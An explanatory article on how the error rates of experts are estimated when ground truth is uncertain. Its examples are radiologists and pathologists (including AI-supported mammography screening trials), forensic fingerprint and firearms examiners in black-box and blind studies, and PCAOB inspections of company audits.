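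Geijer and Geijer also warn that in many of these studies the specialist's reading was the reference standard. A few researchers checked both readings against a firmer diagnosis. In one study of 4,534 brain and spine scans, specialists disagreed with the original report in a clinically important way on 7.7%. Where a firmer diagnosis existed, the specialist was more accurate in 84% of cases. If that held for all the disagreements, the original radiologists were wrong about roughly 6.5% of the scans and the specialists about 1.2%. Neither figure includes scans that both misread.

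Second opinions in pathology also require deciding which discrepancies matter. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* examined 93 randomly chosen consultations in Nova Scotia. Ten (11%) differed from the original report in ways that oncologists agreed would have a medium or high impact on treatment. But agreement on the size of the impact was low, with a kappa of 0.36 between two medical oncologists and 0.20 between two radiation oncologists.

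### Breast biopsies and the limits of a consensus

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested 115 pathologists from eight US states, who each read 60 slides from a set of 240. Three internationally known specialists had already read every slide separately, then met to settle their disagreements. The diagnosis they agreed on for each slide was the reference standard.

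The diagnoses fall into four groups. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancer-like cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
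| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |

The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of readings overall, but that figure depends on the mix of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but makes up only 4 to 10% of biopsies in practice. If a quarter of biopsies were invasive cancer, 7% were atypia and the rest were DCIS or benign, the same pathologists would agree with the panel on about 84 to 87% of readings.

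However, a diagnosis of atypia would be less reliable in ordinary practice than in the test. Suppose 1,000 ordinary biopsies include 250 invasive cancers, 70 cases of DCIS, 70 of atypia and 610 benign ones. At the test's rates, pathologists would report atypia in about 97, and the panel would agree with only about a third of those reports, compared with 74% in the test. The panel would call most of the rest benign. Elmore and colleagues therefore suggest a second opinion before a woman with atypia starts preventive drugs or has surgery.

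The table's 52% for atypia is how often pathologists disagreed with the panel, which may differ from how often they were wrong. Of the 27 pathologists who read one of the slides the panel called atypia, 9 called it benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS. If the panel was right, 14 of them were wrong. If the slide was really benign, 18 were wrong, and if it was DCIS, 22 were. So at least 14 made an error whichever diagnosis is correct, but the disagreement doesn't show which pathologists were wrong.

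Even that minimum is valid only if the slide has one right answer. Elmore and colleagues describe breast tissue as a continuum on which pathologists impose boundaries, so two pathologists can see the same cells and classify them differently. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. Tracking the women's outcomes would be a better test, although treatment would change many of those outcomes.

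Pathologists do not always agree with themselves either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read their own slides after six months. They repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. If each slide has one correct diagnosis, at least one of two differing readings is wrong, so at least 23% of the atypia readings across both rounds were wrong.

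Discrepancies about invasive cancer are more likely to be plain mistakes. Pathologists called an invasive cancer benign in only 3 of 663 readings, and those errors are hard to attribute to a fine distinction. On one slide, two of the panel's three members initially overlooked a tiny area of invasion and accepted it only after discussion. A majority vote before that discussion would have made the wrong answer the reference standard. But discussion can also do harm if a confident expert talks the others out of a correct diagnosis.

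The pathologists had some idea of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the panel on 82% of readings when they did not want a second opinion and 63% when they did. Still, nearly half of their disagreements with the panel came from readings where they did not want a second opinion.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readings can also provide an estimate of how many cancers neither reader found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking the fish they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For two readers, A and B, the formula is

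estimated total = (cancers found by A × cancers found by B) / cancers found by both

Suppose there are 100 cancers and two readers, A and B, each find 80. If their misses are independent, B finds 80% of the cancers that A found, so both find 64. Together they find 96, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the correct total of 100.

Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, so two readers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 100 cancers, each reader finds 80, and 72 are found by both. Together they have found 88 and missed 12. Multiplying the two readers' counts and dividing by the number found by both gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The estimate leaves out 11 of the 12 cancers that both missed, so the readers seem more accurate than they are.

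Several studies in Geijer and Geijer's review measured how much a second reader adds. The last column shows what two readers would find if their misses were independent:

| Task | One reader finds | Two readers find | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| Lung nodules on CT | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| Barium X-rays of the bowel | 68% | 82% | 90% |
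| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% |

In every study, two readers together found less than expected, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict. In the breast MRI study, each reader found 80 of 100 cancers and together they found 91, so both must have found the same 69. The formula would estimate a total of about 93, which accounts for only two of the nine cancers that both readers missed.

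False alarms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose two readers examine 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. Each finds 80 of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 scans, and their errors are independent. Each then flags 125 scans, about 66 of which are the same, and the formula gives about 236 cancers. Nobody could detect this mistake from the readers' answers alone, because the counts would be the same if there really were 236 cancers and each reader found 53% of them without any false alarms.

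Hui and Walter (1980) showed that a second group of patients can resolve this if the disease is more or less common in that group. Suppose the same readers also examine 1,000 scans from a clinic where 400 patients have cancer. If they never raised false alarms, each would still confirm 53% of the other's flags. With their actual error rates, each would confirm 74%, because more of the flags are now real cancers. The two groups provide six independent counts, which are enough to find the six unknowns (each reader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of patients with cancer in each group) as long as the readers do better than chance.

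The method assumes that the readers' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition. It also assumes that each reader is equally accurate in both groups, which is false if tumours at the clinic are larger and easier to see.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for several readers that needs only one group of patients and allows more than two possible diagnoses. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority view, and compares each reader with these answers to estimate how often she mistakes, say, atypia for benign tissue. It then recalculates the most likely answer for each case, giving more weight to the reliable readers, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. With only two possible diagnoses, the method needs at least three readers.

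Dawid and Skene also assume independent errors. Suppose two of three pathologists trained in the same department and learned to call a certain kind of atypia benign, while the third diagnoses it correctly. The calculation will rate the third as unreliable and give her less weight. Slides that everyone finds difficult cause the same problem, even if the pathologists trained in different places.

### Cancers that appear between screens

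A cancer that every reader misses may still come to light when the woman finds a lump. Breast screening programmes invite women back at regular intervals, so they can check clear mammograms against later diagnoses. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* defines an interval cancer as one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. A programme's sensitivity is then

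sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

In the German programme it was about 70 to 72% between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers check each mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

The tumour in an interval cancer may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screening, so the cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and class each as a true negative, minimal signs, or a false negative. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could see signs of cancer on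 37 of 119 such mammograms (31%).

Suppose a programme finds 75 of 100 cancers at screening and the other 25 appear later. If 31% of those 25 had been visible at screening, readers overlooked about 8. That is about 9% of the cancers they could have seen, compared with the 25% the programme missed. The 9% may itself be too high because of hindsight bias.

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to compare two ways of reading mammograms. It assigned women at random, with equal probability, to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, which cut the reading work by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers,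 Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
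| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer reports that AI support reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result only just met that test. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers presented this comparison only as a description.

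The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years without AI support. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some of them might never have caused any trouble.

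The extra cancers raise the measured sensitivity in either case. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, with the same 82 appearing between screens, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%, so about half of the improvement comes from the larger total. Later screening rounds should help explain the extra cancers. If the AI simply found them earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds.

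Counting interval cancers still leaves out tumours that grow too slowly to appear before the next screen, though a more sensitive test can find some of them straight away. The ScreenTrustMRI trial included women with clear mammograms whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure", according to Hall (2026), *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. To estimate how many cancers readers miss among all women with clear mammograms, researchers would also have to scan a random sample of those rated low-risk.

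## Testing forensic examiners on samples with known answers

A breast cancer that two radiologists missed may still be discovered before the next screening, but a mistaken fingerprint match almost never is. If an examiner concludes that a suspect touched a window, only the person who touched it knows for certain whether that is right. A conviction doesn't confirm the match, because the jury may have relied on the examiner. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) was still reviewing one firearms examiner's testimony 29 years after the jury in the murder trial convicted the defendant.

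In a black-box study, researchers make the samples themselves so that they know the source of each one. They collect prints from people whose identity they know, or fire guns and keep the bullets. They then ask examiners to compare pairs of samples, and record the conclusions without examining how the examiners reached them.

### Fingerprints from known fingers

The FBI and Noblis, a scientific non-profit, ran the first large study of this kind on fingerprints. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports that 169 examiners, most of them volunteers, each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave by accident, and a print collected under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 pairs came from different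 fingers, and to make them hard to tell apart, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked confusingly similar.

The examiners first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use. If it was, they chose between identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) and inconclusive. They made false identifications in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.1%) and false exclusions in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Five examiners made a false identification, and 85% made at least one false exclusion. Asked about their past work, 65% of the participants said they were not aware of having made a false exclusion since their training.

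No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught all six. False exclusions overlapped more, as radiologists' misses do. The researchers estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude 0.85% of same-finger pairs, compared with about 0.3% if their errors were independent.

The figure of 0.1% is the share of comparisons between different fingers that examiners wrongly called matches. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, wrongly explains it as one mistake in every 1,000 declared matches. The share of declared matches that are wrong depends on how often the two prints really come from the same finger. Suppose the same examiners make 10,000 comparisons and only 100 are of the same finger, as might happen with long lists of candidates from a database. They would make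 about 61 correct identifications and 15 false ones, so about one match in five would be wrong. The real share would probably be lower, since most candidates on such a list look less alike than the pairs in the study.

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of the same pairs again, without knowing they had seen them before. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). Most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Of the errors they saw again, examiners repeated 68 of 226 false exclusions and none of four false identifications. They also made no new false identifications on 645 randomly chosen pairs from different fingers.

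### Why no errors does not mean an error rate of zero

A run of 645 pairs without a false identification sets an upper limit on the true rate. If examiners make a mistake with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 645 trials the limit is about 0.47%, or three times the rate in the first test. An examiner who has passed 100 tests without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 3%.

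The FBI has since replaced its database with a larger one that can find prints from the wrong people that look even more similar. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test in which 156 examiners gave 14,224 answers on pairs from the new system. Each examiner was given 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers but did not know the proportion, according to To and Cuellar's *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026). The examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of the different-finger pairs and false exclusions in 4.2% of the same-finger pairs.

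False exclusions fell by less than the change from 7.5% to 4.2% suggests, because the newer study's percentages include prints that examiners rejected as unusable. Calculated the same way, the 2011 figure was 5.3%. One participant made most of the false identifications in the newer study, and without that person the rate would have been less than half as high. The newer study found no evidence that the larger database had made false identifications more common.

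### The President's science advisers

In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) how to strengthen forensic science. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), sets two requirements for any method that matches samples by their features. "Foundational validity" means that studies have shown the method to be accurate, repeatable by the same examiner and reproducible by others, and have measured its error rates. "Validity as applied" means that the examiner used the method properly in a particular case. PCAST held that only black-box studies can establish foundational validity for methods that depend on human judgment, and it did not accept experience or professional practice as a substitute.

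PCAST also wanted courts to hear the upper confidence limit of an error rate along with the estimate. Six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons is about 1 in 680, but the upper limit is roughly 1 in 350 if the comparisons are independent. PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, though with more false identifications than many jurors would expect. It found that firearms comparison fell short of that standard because there were too few well-designed studies, and that bite-mark comparison was far from meeting it.

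The FBI (2016) disputed many of the report's conclusions, and the attorney general, Loretta Lynch, declined to adopt its recommendations. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, objected to the report's logic. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that it showed commonly used disciplines in an unfavourable light. Ely, of the National Association of Attorneys General, pointed out that the report did not bind any prosecutor or court. All these bodies had an interest in keeping the evidence admissible. But a shortage of good studies shows only that nobody has measured how often firearms examiners are wrong, not that they are often wrong. PCAST (2017) responded to comments in an addendum the following January.

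### What to do with "inconclusive"

In a much larger firearms study published later, FBI researchers Monson, Smith and Peters had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The false positive rate (identifications among pairs from different guns) was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. The false negative rate (eliminations among pairs from the same gun) was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. Examiners also gave many inconclusive answers, which these rates count as correct.

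An invented set of results shows how much this matters:

| True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 700 | 270 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Different guns | 10 | 500 | 490 | 1,000 |

The same answers produce three pairs of error rates:

| Treatment of inconclusives | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 10 / 1,000 = 1.0% | 30 / 1,000 = 3.0% |
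| Left out | 10 / 500 = 2.0% | 30 / 730 = 4.1% |
| Counted as errors | 510 / 1,000 = 51.0% | 300 / 1,000 = 30.0% |

The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recalculated the FBI study's results for cartridge cases. The false positive rate was 0.92% when every inconclusive answer was counted as an elimination and 51.4% when every one was counted as an identification. The false negative rate ranged from 1.76% to 25.6%. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends this kind of calculation for medical tests because it shows the lowest and highest error rates possible given the answers.

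Examiners argue that "inconclusive" is never wrong, because it makes no claim about the source. A bullet that hit a wall may carry too few marks to compare, and then "inconclusive" is the best answer. But an examiner can also avoid mistakes on a test's hard questions by answering "inconclusive" to all of them. Cuellar said in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that she would not give a student credit for answering an exam question that way.

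Leaving the inconclusives out can give absurd results, though it seems a fair compromise because a juror who hears a definite conclusion wants to know how often definite conclusions are wrong. Some laboratories do not let examiners eliminate a gun because of differences in fine marks alone. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, looked separately at the participants in the FBI study who had made no such eliminations. Almost all their answers on bullets from different guns were inconclusive, and the few definite ones were false identifications. Their false positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusives counted as correct and 100% with inconclusives left out.

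Luby and Kadane propose dividing the inconclusives according to who gave them. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the other six never do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight find the same bullet inconclusive and reach a conclusion on the rest, the bullet is the cause. Real results fall in between, so the researchers calculate

share due to examiners = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

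and treat only that share as potential errors. In the fingerprint study, examiners were unanimous about many of the pairs. In the bullet study they varied much more, from some who never answered "inconclusive" to some who did so more than 90% of the time. The method has a blind spot, however. If all examiners avoid the same hard pairs because they know they are taking a test, the formula attributes their caution to the pairs.

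An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. In the bullet study, examiners reached no conclusion on 66% of pairs from different guns but only 22% of pairs from the same gun. "Inconclusive" was therefore three times as likely when the gun was not the source, which should count slightly in a defendant's favour, though a jury would probably treat it as neutral. With fingerprints, inconclusive answers were instead about twice as common when the prints came from the same finger.

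### The statisticians' critique of firearms studies

Cuellar and colleagues examined 28 black-box studies of firearms comparison and concluded that all had flaws serious enough to make them invalid as evidence for the field. Besides the treatment of inconclusives, they objected to missing answers and to how the studies' researchers chose participants and materials and calculated uncertainty.

Participants were often volunteers, who may be more skilled or more confident than other examiners. The guns and ammunition were also not representative of those used in crimes. Luby and Kadane note that the FBI study used three types of gun and one brand of ammunition. Its researchers fired each gun 30 to 60 times before collecting samples, so that it would leave consistent marks. None of the 28 studies reported using damaged or corroded guns.

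More than 30% of the answers in the FBI study were missing, because examiners dropped out or skipped items. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 pairs from different guns and get 700 answers, of which 7 are false identifications, an error rate of 1%. If the examiners would have got 5% of the other 300 wrong, the true rate is 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%. The true rate could also be lower than the measured one, if the examiners who left were busy but competent.

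The confidence intervals may be the most serious problem. Monson's team reported an interval for cartridge cases of 0.548% to 1.57%, calculated as if all the guns were equally easy to tell apart. Examiners rated none of the same-gun comparisons from one Beretta pistol as hard, but 62% of those from another pistol of the same model. If false identifications depend mostly on which guns the researchers happened to pick, a thousand comparisons with a few guns provide little more information than a few comparisons. The study used 37 guns for cartridge cases, enough for only 18 pairs with no gun in common. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 18 independent pairs is consistent with an error rate as high as about 17%.

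Cuellar and colleagues used a more exact method and calculated that the interval should extend to at least 18%. That figure is the worst case the data cannot exclude, not an estimate of how often examiners are wrong. It could shrink a lot if researchers showed that errors did not cluster by gun.

*Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how the study was designed to be demanding, with challenging comparisons and a double-blind design, in which the staff who deal with examiners do not know the answers either. Difficult pairs should raise the measured error rate, which may offset some of the effect of using volunteers, but nobody knows by how much. For fingerprints, Ulery and colleagues argued that a representative sample was not feasible because no list of all US examiners existed.

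Later researchers have responded to some of the criticisms. In Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons that included damaged bullets. The statistician Alicia Carriquiry, who has also criticised black-box studies, told Undark that firearms comparison is not junk science. She said that high-resolution microscopy and proper statistical methods give good results, and that the problem is that examiners judge the marks subjectively.

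### Slipping tests into real casework

Participants in all these studies knew that they were taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's crime laboratory, has tried to test examiners without their knowledge, much as researchers test doctors by sending actors to clinics. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory began mixing mock firearms cases with real ones in December 2015. Staff avoid guns from the laboratory's own collection because examiners might recognise the marks. They fire their own guns or ones that the police are about to destroy, according to CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University.

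Examiners know that any case could be a test. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, offered a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged a dollar to anyone who mistook a real case for one. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime. Stout's staff have also struggled to make bullets that look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall.

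Neuman and colleagues reported no wrong identifications or eliminations, but many inconclusive answers. By the 3/n rule, even 300 comparisons without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 1%. The Houston programme also covers fingerprints, and CSAFE reports that staff put 376 prints into 144 mock cases over two years. Good-quality prints were more than twice as likely as the worst ones to lead to a correct conclusion. These tests can also reveal faults in the database search, unlike studies that give examiners ready-made pairs.

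In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, Stout and others studied how knowing about a test affects examiners, using cases in which examiners had recognised a secret test. Three of the 11 firearms examiners had recognised some of the mock samples. Undark reports that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Earlier evidence also suggested that examiners give this answer more often in tests than in real cases. In a 2022 survey, firearms examiners said about 20% of their real cases were inconclusive, while the figure in some black-box studies was above 50%.

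If examiners call hard pairs inconclusive in a test but reach conclusions on similar pairs at work, black-box studies will underestimate their errors. In the invented results, examiners gave inconclusive answers on 500 of the 1,000 pairs from different guns. Suppose that in real cases they would have reached a conclusion on 300 of those 500 pairs and made a false identification on 5% of the 300. Those 15 additional errors would raise the false identification rate from 1.0% to 2.5%.

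The Houston evidence for this is suggestive but weak. It comes from a few examiners in one laboratory, and nobody randomised which of them recognised a test. Unusually clean or odd-looking bullets might be both easier to recognise as tests and harder to match. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run a large firearms study, told Undark that several problems prevented firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation into concerns about it. The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror, by contrast, wrote that the data refuted the validity of black-box studies as conducted so far. That goes too far, because a study in which examiners know they are being tested can still show what they get wrong when trying to be careful.

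### In court

Under the Daubert standard, which governs scientific testimony in US federal and many state courts, judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), by Khan and Carriquiry, reports that judges nearly always find the rate low enough to admit the evidence, often because of black-box studies. Critics now also raise the statistical objections in court. An *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) in an Iowa appeal cites Khan and Carriquiry's criticisms and the Houston tests.

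Undark reported in March 2026 that some courts had barred firearms examiners' testimony in recent years, while others followed precedent and allowed it. Some judges have instead let examiners say only that a bullet is "consistent with" a particular gun. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) conclude in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony* that this restriction does not work.

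Better studies would help judges more than careful wording would, but they may be slow to arrive. Carriquiry told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for this kind of research in 2024. Stout estimates that the United States has about 900 firearms examiners. A laboratory copying Houston's programme would need staff to create test cases in addition to doing real casework.

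## Regulators' re-inspection of finished company audits

A listed company prepares its own accounts, and an outside audit firm checks them on behalf of investors. The auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter. At many companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the company's procedures for keeping errors out of its books. Neither opinion is a guarantee, because auditors test samples of transactions.

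Investors can rarely check audits themselves. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, gives the example of a venture that Meta set up for a data centre in Louisiana. Whether the venture's assets and debts belong on Meta's balance sheet depends on who controls its main activities, and the contracts that determine this are not public. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), has read the contracts, but investors have only EY's description of its audit work.

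Auditors keep a file of working papers that record what they tested and found. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, reviews some of these files. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. In 2025, its staff looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

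### From selection to published finding

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors chose 48 because of risks, such as a greater chance of a serious misstatement, and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to look at current topics, including audit work that Deloitte had sent to offshore centres. Inspectors read only part of each file and concentrated on the difficult areas. They examined revenue in 51 audits.

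If the work seems inadequate, the inspectors describe the problem in a comment form and the firm responds. The PCAOB's staff then draft a report. The firm has 30 days to dispute the draft, and the board can change it. After the board issues the final report, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review a finding. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the published report, which does not name the audited companies.

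Deloitte had three audits in Part I.A. At a consumer goods company, it had not tested any controls over the prices that some business units used to record revenue. It had relied on those controls when deciding how many sales to check, so its sample was too small. At a materials company, it used the company's own report on customer discounts without testing the report's accuracy, and it had no reasonable basis for its estimate of unpaid bills. At a financial company, some revenue depended on the date a contract took effect, and Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of those dates.

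### Weak evidence and wrong accounts

A Part I.A deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. The accounts may still have been correct, including the prices, discounts and dates in Deloitte's three cases. An auditor can also do everything the standards require and still miss a well-hidden fraud.

The PCAOB has a separate category for audits whose opinion turned out to be incorrect because of something the inspection uncovered, for example when the company had to restate its accounts (correct figures it had already published). Deloitte had no audits in this category in 2025. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade body, reports one restatement among 312 inspected audits. That total matches the number inspected at the six largest firms, which had 39 audits in Part I.A, so about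 one in 39 deficient audits led to a restatement.

That figure is a minimum. Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, and they cannot question the company's managers or look at its books. The PCAOB says it often cannot tell whether the accounts were misstated. A restatement is much better evidence than an inspection finding that accounts were wrong, but it happens only if someone finds the mistake and the company corrects it.

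In *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (2019), the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia used confidential inspection data to compare the findings of the PCAOB and of audit firms' internal inspections with the indirect measures of audit quality that academics use. Restatements were among the few measures associated with the inspectors' judgments. This suggests that accounts are more likely to be wrong when their audit was deficient, even if most of those accounts are right. Some of the association may arise because an inspection can prompt a restatement.

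### What a deficiency rate covers

The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects are not a representative sample. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, called them a "non-statistical sample" in June 2026, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Choosing risky audits probably makes the deficiency rate higher than it is across all audits, much as requesting autopsies only in doubtful cases would raise the rate of diagnostic errors found. Inspectors read only part of each file, which lowers the rate because they miss deficiencies elsewhere in it.

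Random selection avoids the first problem, but inspectors choose few audits this way. In 2024 and 2025, they found deficiencies in 12 of the 96 Deloitte audits they had chosen for risk and in none of the 24 they had chosen at random. If audits in both groups were equally likely to be deficient, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. By the 3/n rule, finding no deficiencies in 24 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

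Combining the random selections from all the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) would give a better estimate. If each firm had 12, and five of the 48 audits in a year were deficient, the rate would be between about 3% and 23%. That range is still too wide to detect most changes from one year to the next.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for each of the largest firms:

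| Share of inspected audits in Part I.A | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It was 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The 8% is therefore less of a break with the past than it looks from the last three years alone. Deloitte's rate was 4% in 2020.

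The rates for BDO and Grant Thornton are less precise because inspectors reviewed only 29 and 27 of their audits, respectively, in 2025. The fault rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) gives the sample size as 103 audits. This rate may not be comparable with the others, since a fault in a brokerage audit is not necessarily as serious as a Part I.A deficiency.

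### Better audits or a weaker inspector

The firms attribute the fall to better work. EY told Accounting Today that its 5% rate was the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The PCAOB had credited the improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, training and supervision, according to CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025).

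Inspections may also have made auditors more careful. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), Aobdia found that audit firms and their clients tended to move towards the standard needed to pass. This is an improvement for auditors who were below the standard, but inspections give the others little reason to do more.

EY also dropped 84 audit clients between January 2023 and August 2024. If these were the hardest companies to audit, its rate would have fallen even without any change in its work on the remaining clients. Investors in the 84 companies would be no better off unless the next auditor did a better job.

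George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, he puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. He projects that their 2025 rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. However, these projections extend a line through two or three points and leave out the low rates of 2020 and 2021.

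Kramer's main concern is political pressure. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Kramer also noticed that the board dated all four firms' previous reports the same day, but dated the latest ones on three different days between 21 May and 22 July 2026, with EY's last. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about it. He admits that his theory means "piling one speculation on top of another", but he thinks crediting the whole fall to better audits is even more speculative.

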